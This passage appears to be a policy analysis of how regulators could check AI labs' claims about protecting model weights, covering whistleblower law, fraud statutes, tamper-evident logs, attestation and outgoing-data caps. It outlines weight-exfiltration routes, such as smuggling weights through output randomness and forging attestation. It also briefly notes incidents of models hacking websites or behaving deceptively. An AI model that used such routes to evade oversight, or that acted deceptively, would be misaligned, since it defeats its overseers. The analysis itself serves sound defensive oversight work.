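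Covered employees, a smaller group responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger when nobody has broken the law. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

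The definition includes risks from how a lab stores a model. A security engineer could therefore argue that badly guarded weights are a catastrophic risk because a thief could use them to make a biological weapon. A thief's use of the model to hack a power grid would be harder to fit, because the definition covers cyberattacks only if no human meaningfully supervises them.

The table applies these provisions to some possible disclosures. A court might read the less certain cases differently.

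| Disclosure | Would California's law protect it? |
|---|---|
| An employee tells the attorney general that the lab is breaking a weight-security rule in its published framework | Yes |
| A security engineer tells a manager that spies could steal the weights and use them to make a biological weapon | Probably, if the engineer counts as a covered employee |
| An employee tells a manager that the research forum is easy to hack | Probably not, unless the framework promised to protect it |
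| A contractor reports any of these | Probably not |
| An employee tells an outside evaluator or a journalist | No |

SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, which is a serious gap because labs often hire them to attack and evaluate models. It also doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluators such as METR.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report problems anonymously inside the company. The lab must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must give its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses, a summary of the reports and its responses. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, a lab can inform covered employees of their rights by sending them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. Under this system, a memo like Aschenbrenner's should reach the directors without its writer having to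 go around management.

Anonymity may fail, though. LawAI points out that employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a problem, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

The official penalty for retaliation is also small, up to $10,000 per violation according to LawAI. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions penalties of up to $1 million, but that figure seems to apply to the law's transparency rules. An employee's lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent. The employee can seek damages, a court order and legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer has to prove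 it would have acted the same way anyway.

### A federal bill and restrictive exit agreements

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close several of these gaps. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and it would cover reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so a warning about OpenAI's forum could have qualified. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

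Contracts can also keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then removed the provision, released most former employees from their promises and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities.

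SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, as Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes. Labs can still ask staff to promise not to talk to journalists or outside evaluators, and labs have a legitimate interest in keeping technical secrets.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Nobody has yet contradicted an AI lab's security claims in as much detail as Peiter Zatko contradicted Twitter's. Zatko, a well-known hacker, became Twitter's head of security in late 2020, a few months after teenagers tricked its staff and took over celebrities' accounts. Twitter fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a long complaint to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and he testified to the Senate in September.

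Zatko said that about half of Twitter's roughly 7,000 employees had access to sensitive live systems and that the company kept poor records of what they did there. He also said that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software. One of his examples shows how a true statement can mislead. He said executives told the board that 92% of employees' computers had security software installed, but did not mention that the software had found a third of the machines insecure.

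Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance, and that his account was full of inaccuracies. It said only engineering and product staff could access its live systems, and only for a specific business reason. It also said automated checks blocked computers with outdated software from accessing those systems.

A month before Zatko testified, a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. As part of that work, he had looked up information about the Saudi government's critics. The conviction supports Zatko's claim that insiders had too much access, although the spying took place years before Zatko arrived. Other claims remained unproven. Elon Musk cited Zatko's complaint when he tried to back out of his agreement to buy Twitter, but he completed the purchase in October 2022, before the complaint could be tested at trial.

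A 2011 settlement with the FTC had required Twitter to have independent security assessments every two years for a decade. Those assessments did not give the public anything like Zatko's account. An outside assessor might well have confirmed that 92% of the computers had the software, but Zatko knew what the software had found and what the executives had left out.

His access to regulators also depended on his contract. The Wall Street Journal reported that his settlement with Twitter, worth about $7 million, included a confidentiality agreement that still allowed him to complain to government agencies and testify to Congress.

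### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

In late September 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

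The three answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave these explanations:

- Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and he had tried to follow them as they stood. He separately said that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR.
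- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, with permission. She had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed.

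All three denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. They also said OpenAI had never asked them about another rumour, concerning a memo for the board.

In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

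The main disagreement is about whether OpenAI's rules were clear at the time. The written policies, the messages to METR and the approvals from managers would do much to settle it, but OpenAI has not published them. It may have good reasons, since the messages could contain secrets or private information about its staff. Still, OpenAI's public account, unlike the letter's, is not specific enough to check.

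The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI's remaining employees are now more cautious with METR. They have some reason to be, because SB 53 does not protect them for talking to an evaluator, even one their employer invited in.

### How much weight staff evidence deserves

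An auditor sees the systems and records that the lab shows them, usually for a few weeks. Employees remain after the auditor leaves, and may know that the inventory omits a copy of the weights or that a manager refused to pay for better logs. This makes them especially useful for learning about a lab's effort on security, which leaves fewer traces than its controls do.

Each employee sees only part of a company. An engineer who complains that nobody monitors a server may not know that another team does. The two people who spoke to the Times were confident that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its AI, but they may have been repeating what executives told them. A regulator should ask how a witness knows something and then check the relevant system.

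An insider's grievance is a weaker reason to doubt their report than it may seem, because people who report problems often lose their jobs, so many accurate reports will come from people with a grievance. Aschenbrenner and Zatko both raised security concerns internally before they were dismissed, and went public afterwards. Documents from before the dispute deserve more weight than anything a witness says after it.

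Retaliation can make this evidence less informative. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a lab is 50% likely to be careless, and each year it receives a specific, documented warning from inside 30% of careless labs and 5% of careful ones. A warning should raise its estimate to 86%, and a year without one should lower it to 42%. If fear of retaliation keeps most current staff quiet, warnings might come from only 6% of careless labs and 4% of careful ones, mainly from people who have already left. A warning would then raise the estimate only to 60%, and a year without one would barely lower it.

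Staff can also expose secrets. A detailed memo about a lab's weaknesses would help a spy, who could steal it from any journalist or outside researcher with a copy. Labs therefore have good reason to restrict whom staff may tell, provided that staff still have a safe way to report problems. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. The state could also protect disclosures to auditors and evaluators whom the lab has formally admitted, under written rules about what staff may share. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for rules of this kind.

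Auditors could also use the internal channel by reading the quarterly summaries that go to a lab's directors and checking whether the lab had fixed the security problems its staff reported. If a lab with thousands of employees has no security complaints in a year, the auditor should ask whether staff trust the channel, though the lab may be unusually well run.

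## Legal penalties for false security claims

American courts and several federal agencies can make an insider's account easier to check. They can force a company to hand over internal emails and test results, question its staff under oath, and compare what the company said about its security with what its engineers knew at the time.

Most of these laws punish false statements rather than weak security, so a badly protected lab that has promised very little may not have broken any of them.

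### The False Claims Act

This law lets the US government recover money from companies that cheat it. A security case has four elements:

- The company made a false claim. An invoice can count even if it does not mention security, because billing under a contract while hiding a breach of an important term can mislead by omission.
- The company knew the claim was false, avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest mistake is not enough.
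- The falsehood was material, meaning that it would tend to influence a decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if an agency knows about a violation and pays anyway, this is strong evidence that the violation was not material.
- The claim sought government money.

A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim.

Insiders can sue on the government's behalf. The court keeps the suit secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over, and that decision often takes years. The insider usually receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes the case and up to 30% if it does not. Honeywell Aerospace, for example, agreed to pay $2,042,518.80 under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026). The insider's share was $375,823.46, or 18%, and Honeywell paid another $350,000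 for her legal costs.

The table lists the best-known security cases of recent years and those of 2026. The companies settled, so the third column contains allegations.

| Defendant and date | Amount | Alleged falsehood | Who sued first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, July 2022 | $9 million | Overstated its compliance with security rules in order to win contracts | Former head of cybersecurity |
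| Penn State, October 2024 | $1.25 million | Gave misleading dates for adding missing controls | Former chief information officer of a university laboratory |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | $8.4 million | Billed for work on a system without the required security plan | Former director of engineering |
| Illumina, July 2025 | $9.8 million | Said its gene-sequencing software met recognised security standards | Former director of platform management |
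| Georgia Tech, September 2025 | $875,000 | Reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist | Two members of its cybersecurity team |
| LOGZONE, June 2026 | $507,144 | Reported a perfect score of 110 | No insider mentioned |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2.04 million | Billed for work while two networks fell short of the rules | An employee |
| ILC Dover, November 2026 | $13 million | Billed for work without meeting security terms | An insider |
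| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | $5 million | Billed four federal agencies without meeting security terms | Former employee |

Insiders started all of these cases except LOGZONE's, which began when government assessors checked the company's systems. According to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026), they gave it −170, close to the lowest possible score. Assessments and legal penalties can reinforce each other, because a company that has to report a score gives the government a specific claim to disprove.

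The government can bring a False Claims Act case without a breach. It alleged no breach in its cases against Penn State, Georgia Tech, Raytheon, Illumina, LOGZONE or Honeywell. Brenna Jenny, the Justice Department official who oversees these cases, said they are "not about data breaches" but "premised on misrepresentations", according to ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*. This makes the Act much more useful than breach-reporting laws for penalizing AI labs' false security claims, since nobody has to discover a theft first.

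The settlements reveal less than a trial would. Honeywell admitted no liability, and its agreement identifies neither the contract nor the missing controls. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports that ILC Dover's parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling. Hogan Lovells (2026) notes that the department rarely takes over and litigates such cases, so few of these allegations reach a judge or jury.

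Legal penalties are also slow. The Honeywell employee sued in March 2022, but the alleged violations continued until the end of 2023, and the settlement came in August 2026. An early case against Cisco lasted from 2011 to 2019 (whistleblower.law, *Uptick in FCA Settlements Underscores that Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*), a period in which an AI lab would have replaced its best model many times.

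### Would it deter a lab?

A lab that sells to the government could face such a suit over its contract, the security score it reports or its yearly CMMC affirmation. But if the contract covers only the government's documents, a false statement about a separate system that stores model weights might not be material. The simplest remedy would be for agencies to require labs to protect model weights in their contracts. A suit could still fail on materiality if agencies kept paying labs they knew fell short.

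The sums are small for a lab. Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (2026), a press release from the insider's lawyers, calls that settlement a record for a cybersecurity case. In the worked example, carelessness saves a lab $100 million a year, so a careless lab would save far more than it paid even if it had to pay $13 million every year.

The maximum is much larger. If a court treated an entire $200 million contract as the government's loss, triple damages would be $600 million. That would deter carelessness if being careless raised the lab's yearly chance of paying by at least 17 percentage points. Honeywell paid about twice the government's agreed loss of $972,628, which suggests that a real settlement would be far lower.

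Cybersecurity enforcement under the US False Claims Act is growing but still small. McLean's *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory* reports that the Justice Department recovered $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in a year. That is less than 1% of the $6.8 billion recovered under the Act in fiscal 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026).

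### SEC v. SolarWinds

Securities law covers false statements to investors, whether or not the company has government customers. In October 2023, after the Russian intrusion at SolarWinds, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The case is the most important test of how securities law applies to security claims.

The SEC's strongest claims concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, in which the company told customers that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. The SEC quoted internal messages and presentations that described poor password practices and excessive access. It argued that the statement's intended audience was irrelevant because investors could read it too.

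In July 2024 a federal judge in New York allowed the fraud claims about the Security Statement to go ahead and dismissed most of the rest:

| What the SEC challenged | Result |
|---|---|
| Specific claims about passwords and access in the Security Statement | Survived |
| General praise of its security in blog posts, podcasts and press releases | Dismissed as puffery, meaning talk too vague for investors to rely on |
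| Warnings about cyberattacks in its filings, including those for its share sale | Dismissed; the warnings were adequate |
| Its first filings about the attack, in December 2020 | Dismissed; they were not misleading |
| Weak cybersecurity as a failure of accounting controls | Dismissed; those rules cover financial accounting |

The judge did not decide whether the Security Statement was false, because at that stage the SEC only had to make plausible allegations. The case never reached trial. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle in principle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's "discretion" and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

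The dismissal left the 2024 ruling in place. Other judges do not have to follow it, but investors and the SEC can cite it. Federal enforcement has probably become less likely, as Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* suggests. Companies also face private suits, and SolarWinds had already agreed to pay shareholders $26 million to settle one.

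The ruling matters to labs that sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to do so. The cover states that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy, so any check on Anthropic's security claims would come mainly from later lawsuits. Once such a document takes effect, buyers of the shares can sue over an important falsehood or omission without proving that the company knew about it. Securities fraud rules also apply to private share sales, so an unlisted lab could be liable for lying to investors in a funding round, though the plaintiff would have to prove intent or recklessness.

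Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, 2026). After the SolarWinds case, long warnings that a lab might be hacked seem fairly safe legally. But a warning that something *might* happen can still mislead if the lab knows it already has.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against deceptive claims to customers, including business customers. It must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and would matter to their choices. It does not have to show that the company intended to deceive.

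The FTC's case against the video-call company Zoom shows how precisely a security claim can be tested. Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, which should mean that only a call's participants can decrypt it. The FTC alleged in 2020 that Zoom kept keys that could have let it access customers' meetings, and that it used weaker encryption than it promised. The final order, in 2021, barred Zoom from misrepresenting its security and required independent assessments every two years for 20 years. Zoom paid no fine, but violating the order could lead to one.

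An order like this could let a regulator require recurring audits of a lab without a new law. But Twitter was under a similar order while the problems Zatko described were allegedly occurring, so the audits would need to be thorough.

The FTC is now investigating labs. In October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long, and the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Curi also reported that an FTC spokesperson later confirmed demands for testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, without naming them.

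With both marketing materials and incident records, the FTC's lawyers could compare the labs' claims with their practice, much as the SEC did with SolarWinds. But the inquiry followed incidents in which labs' own models hacked websites or behaved deceptively, and nobody outside it knows whether the FTC is asking how well the labs protect their weights. The FTC would also have to show that false claims about the security of weights mattered to customers. This is harder than with claims about customers' own data, because a stolen model may harm other people without harming the lab's customers.

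### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 covers labs' security claims most directly, and it penalises false statements separately from violations of a framework. The text in AGORA bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making false statements about following their frameworks. Only large developers face a penalty, and only California's attorney general can sue for it.

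A statement does not count as a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. At $1 million each, the attorney general would have to prove 100 violations a year to offset the saving from carelessness in the worked example.

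A lab's policies may also differ in legal status. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes one framework, which covers the protection of weights, as the company's means of complying with SB 53. It describes the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy might not violate the duty to follow the framework, but lying about having kept that promise could still violate the broader ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk.

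The table brings these laws together, with contract law for answers to individual customers.

| Lab's statement | Who could sue | What they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, invoice or security score sent to a federal agency | Justice Department or an insider | A material falsehood, made knowingly or recklessly, in a claim for money |
| Statement about following its SB 53 framework | California's attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement outside the good-faith exception |
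| Registration statement for a public share sale | Buyers of the shares | A material falsehood or omission |
| Public security page that investors also read | SEC or investors | A material falsehood and intent or recklessness; investors must also show reliance and loss |
| Advertising or privacy policy | FTC | A claim likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them |
| Answer to a customer's security questionnaire | That customer | Usually a broken contract term, or a falsehood the customer relied on and lost money by |

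A plaintiff would struggle to prove false Anthropic's claim to be "highly protected against most attackers", because "highly" and "most" have no fixed meaning. Its statement that two people must approve access to model weights is much easier to test. A court could order Anthropic to produce its access records and ask whether its managers knew of exceptions.

### The incentive to be vague

This discourages labs from making specific security claims, which are the most useful but also the legally riskiest. The judge in SolarWinds dismissed the claims about general praise and let those about passwords proceed. A lab's lawyers could reasonably advise replacing "two people must approve access" with "we use appropriate access controls". A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected similarly to California's ban, arguing that companies would find it safest not to discuss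 catastrophic risk at all.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, if false claims are impossible and disclosure is free, sellers with good products will reveal their quality, and buyers will assume the worst about sellers who stay silent. Under those conditions, a careful lab that really does require two approvals would gain by saying so.

But even a careful lab takes risks when it discloses details of its security. If it publishes specific statements about 40 controls, and each has an independent 1% chance of an exception that nobody has noticed, there is a 33% chance that at least one statement is wrong. If the lab is sued, it might win because the mistake was honest, but only after handing over its records and paying its lawyers. The details could also help attackers. A lab's silence is therefore only weak evidence that it has something to hide.

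The best response is to require specific statements. Pentagon contractors have to report a security score, so they cannot just call their security "robust". LOGZONE reported a score of 110, which was easy to compare with the assessors' −170. SB 53 is much less demanding. A lab might satisfy the law's requirement to describe how it secures unreleased weights with a few general paragraphs.

A regulator could instead require labs to answer fixed questions, such as how many copies of the weights exist, how many people can read each one, and when an outside team last tried to steal them. A named executive could sign the answers, and the lab could submit them confidentially. California already lets labs redact their published documents for security reasons, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could later check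 what a lab had left out.

The questions on the form would need frequent revision, and labs would still tend to work hardest on whatever it asked about. The good-faith exception should protect a lab that missed a copy despite counting carefully, but not one that never tried to count.

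## Tamper-evident logs and remote attestation

An executive who signs a false statement about security may not face consequences until years later. Computers can produce evidence that is harder to falsify. A lab can keep logs that it cannot rewrite without outsiders noticing, and some chips can send signed reports about the software they are running.

### Building a log that nobody can quietly rewrite

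Suppose a lab logs every request to use its weights, and an administrator deletes an embarrassing entry. A tamper-evident log would expose the deletion, whereas an auditor who arrives months later might never discover it from an ordinary log.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

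In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who alters entry 500 has to recompute every later entry, so the last hash in the chain changes. An outsider who kept the original last hash can detect the alteration, but only by recomputing the chain, which is slow if the log has a billion entries. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system that records every update to a model in a hash chain.

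A Merkle tree makes the check fast. In a log with four entries, A to D, the computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB and CD, and then hashes AB and CD together to get the root. To prove that C is in the log, the lab hands over C, the hash of D, and AB. The outsider hashes C, hashes that together with D's hash to get CD, hashes CD together with AB, and checks that the result matches the root. This proof of inclusion needs two hashes from the lab, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, proving that one entry is among a billion takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

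The lab signs the root and the number of entries and sends both to a regulator and an auditor, say every hour. If the lab later changes an old entry, its root will no longer match the one they hold.

A proof of consistency shows that the new version of a log still contains the old one unchanged. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the lab supplies the combined hash of the four new entries, and the outsider checks that the old root and this hash produce the new root. With a billion entries, this proof is about as short as a proof of inclusion. Outsiders also have to compare roots with each other, because a lab could keep two logs and show them to different outsiders.

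Auditors could then choose entry numbers at random and demand each entry with its proof, instead of sampling from a list the lab drew up. For a similar scheme, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching a lab that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are.

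### Certificate Transparency

The best-known tamper-evident logs in use record website certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 hackers broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued hundreds of false certificates. This led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which several organisations run public logs of certificates. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

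Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) identified 16 authorities that had mishandled a move to new logs within a single week. Some or all of the main browsers rejected the resulting certificates.

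In September 2025 the logs exposed a serious error by the Croatian authority Fina, which had issued 12 certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the internet company that runs a service there. Zhang, an outsider, made the discovery public on a mailing list (*Incident Report*, 2025). Fina said the certificates were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

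The first certificate dated from February 2024, so the evidence had been public for 18 months. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains why the company missed it. Cloudflare sells a service that monitors the logs for unauthorized certificates, but the service did not raise alerts for numerical addresses. It also produced more alerts than staff could review, and Cloudflare had not turned it on for all of its domains. The company then mishandled the first two reports from outsiders. It called the detection "a lucky one" because most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have issued them without logging them.

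A lab's log would need the same kind of enforcement. The server holding the key to the weights could refuse to release the key without proof that the request was logged. Somebody also has to read the log, and a regulator could test whether anyone does by planting a few suspicious entries.

### How a machine proves what it is running

A log contains only what the lab's software writes to it, so outsiders need some reason to believe that the software is what the lab says it is. Remote attestation can provide one, in four steps:

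1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and certifies a signing key derived from it.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. This is called measured boot, and the combined hash is the measurement.
3. An outsider sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs a report containing the number and the measurement, so the machine can't simply resend an old report.
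4. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected one.

If the lab publishes its code, anyone can work out the expected measurement, provided the code always compiles to exactly the same program. If the lab keeps the code secret, an auditor could examine it and confirm the measurement to the regulator.

Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory and isolates the program even from the machine's administrators. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a design for protecting weights directly. The weights stay encrypted until the machine passes attestation, when a separate service releases the key. A cloud company's employee who copied the weights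 file would have only the encrypted version.

Nvidia's version of the protection slows ordinary use by only about 5% to 7%, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, which sells such systems. The paper also describes a trial in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain studied the inner workings of a 744-billion-parameter model inside a protected environment. The design lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the developer. The protection slowed this work by 33% to 38%, mostly because of how the research tools ran the model.

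### Systems in use and labs' plans

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, uses both techniques. Apple publishes the measurement of each version of its server software in a tamper-evident log, and the phone sends data only to a server that attests to running a listed version. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says Google and Meta also run similar systems.

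Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, announced an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the company plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak customers' data.

The largest labs have been slower. In August 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI was considering encryption for some conversations (*OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented confidential computing in its products, although Anthropic has published research on it. Ansari blames this on the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology.

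Apple and Cohere designed their systems to keep users' data private. To support a claim about protecting model weights from theft, a lab would have to attest every server that decrypts them. That includes machines for training and research, where staff change the software constantly and need much freer access.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data is simpler than attestation, and an outsider could check it by reading a meter. Under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, sending out a 1-terabyte weight file takes ten days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than that over the network, whatever the method. The cap should allow for compression, because a thief who can compress the weights needs less time to send them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines this risk.

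Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. Anthropic expected eventually to set them low enough to make stealing weights before detection very difficult, which implies they were not yet that low. The announcement gives no figure for the limits. According to the announcement, setting them was also useful because it forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems.

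A tight cap is hard to reconcile with serving customers. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the cluster would send out about 140 terabytes a day, 1,400 times the example cap of 100 gigabytes. That cap might suit a store of weights or a research cluster, but a busy public service would need a more sophisticated method.

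Text compresses much better than weights, so a lab could compress its models' answers and set a lower cap on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing text is what the model would have produced, and that every outgoing message answers an incoming one.

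These checks leave some room to hide data, because a model's choice of words is partly random. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, someone who controlled every output of the 200,000-chip cluster could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that making outputs exactly repeatable would greatly shrink this channel.

An inspector could check a cap by installing a device on each outgoing cable that counts the data and adds a signed total to the log every hour. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a more ambitious device that also hashes the contents of the traffic, so that an inspector can later challenge the lab to produce them. Optical splitters let the lab and the inspector watch each other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team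 of engineers for a few months, but the full design is still untested. Any such meter would miss data that leaves by another route, so somebody also has to inspect the building for other cables and transmitters.

### Unlogged events, flawed code and stray copies

A tamper-evident log can't show events that were never recorded. For example, the setting that turned off Anthropic's contractor filters also turned off the records, and hashing would not have recovered them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that the surrounding system has to ensure that every relevant event reaches the log users inspect. Each machine can add an entry every minute, even if nothing has happened, so that an inspector notices when the entries stop, but this doesn't help with a machine that nobody connected to the log.

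Software with a correct measurement can also be flawed. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of confidential computing, attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". Confidential computing does not restrict a program's network traffic, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in an attested server and send the weights out while every attestation report remained accurate. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable code and a compromised administrator of the service that releases the keys among the things its protection doesn't cover. Someone therefore has to review the code, and a lab that updates its software daily would need a new review for each new measurement.

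A report from a well-guarded server cannot rule out another copy of the weights elsewhere. Thiergart said in 2025 that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A complete log of copying would help an inspector trace new copies, but not those staff made before the log began.

### Attacks by people with access to the chips

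Attestation works only while the keys inside the chip stay secret. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The researchers took a signing key from a fully patched Intel machine and could then forge attestation reports for unprotected software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected workloads. Shortly before, the same group had published a related attack, WireTap, and other researchers had published Battering RAM, but both worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

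Intel and AMD replied that they still considered such attacks out of scope, meaning they had never promised to stop them (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). AMD added that it planned no mitigations. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that physical access is exactly the threat these protections are supposed to address.

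The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company, because an attacker would first have to get into a guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring to a regulator examining a lab that runs its own data centre, since the lab has physical access to the hardware. Attestation is better evidence against carelessness than against deception, because forging reports would be deliberate fraud, probably involving several employees, and a merely careless lab is unlikely to go that far.

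*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, without physical access to the chip. A regulator should stop accepting attestation reports from a chip model once researchers have broken it this way.

The weakness behind the physical attacks is in the chips' memory encryption, which software updates can't fix. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic for now. Work since the attacks has concentrated on proving who looks after a machine:

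- Intel has proposed certificates in which a machine's owner vouches for its chip.
- AMD already had keys that tie a report to a particular cloud company.
- Sakurai's own system lets any organisation vouch for chips from several manufacturers, and checking a certificate takes about 5 milliseconds.

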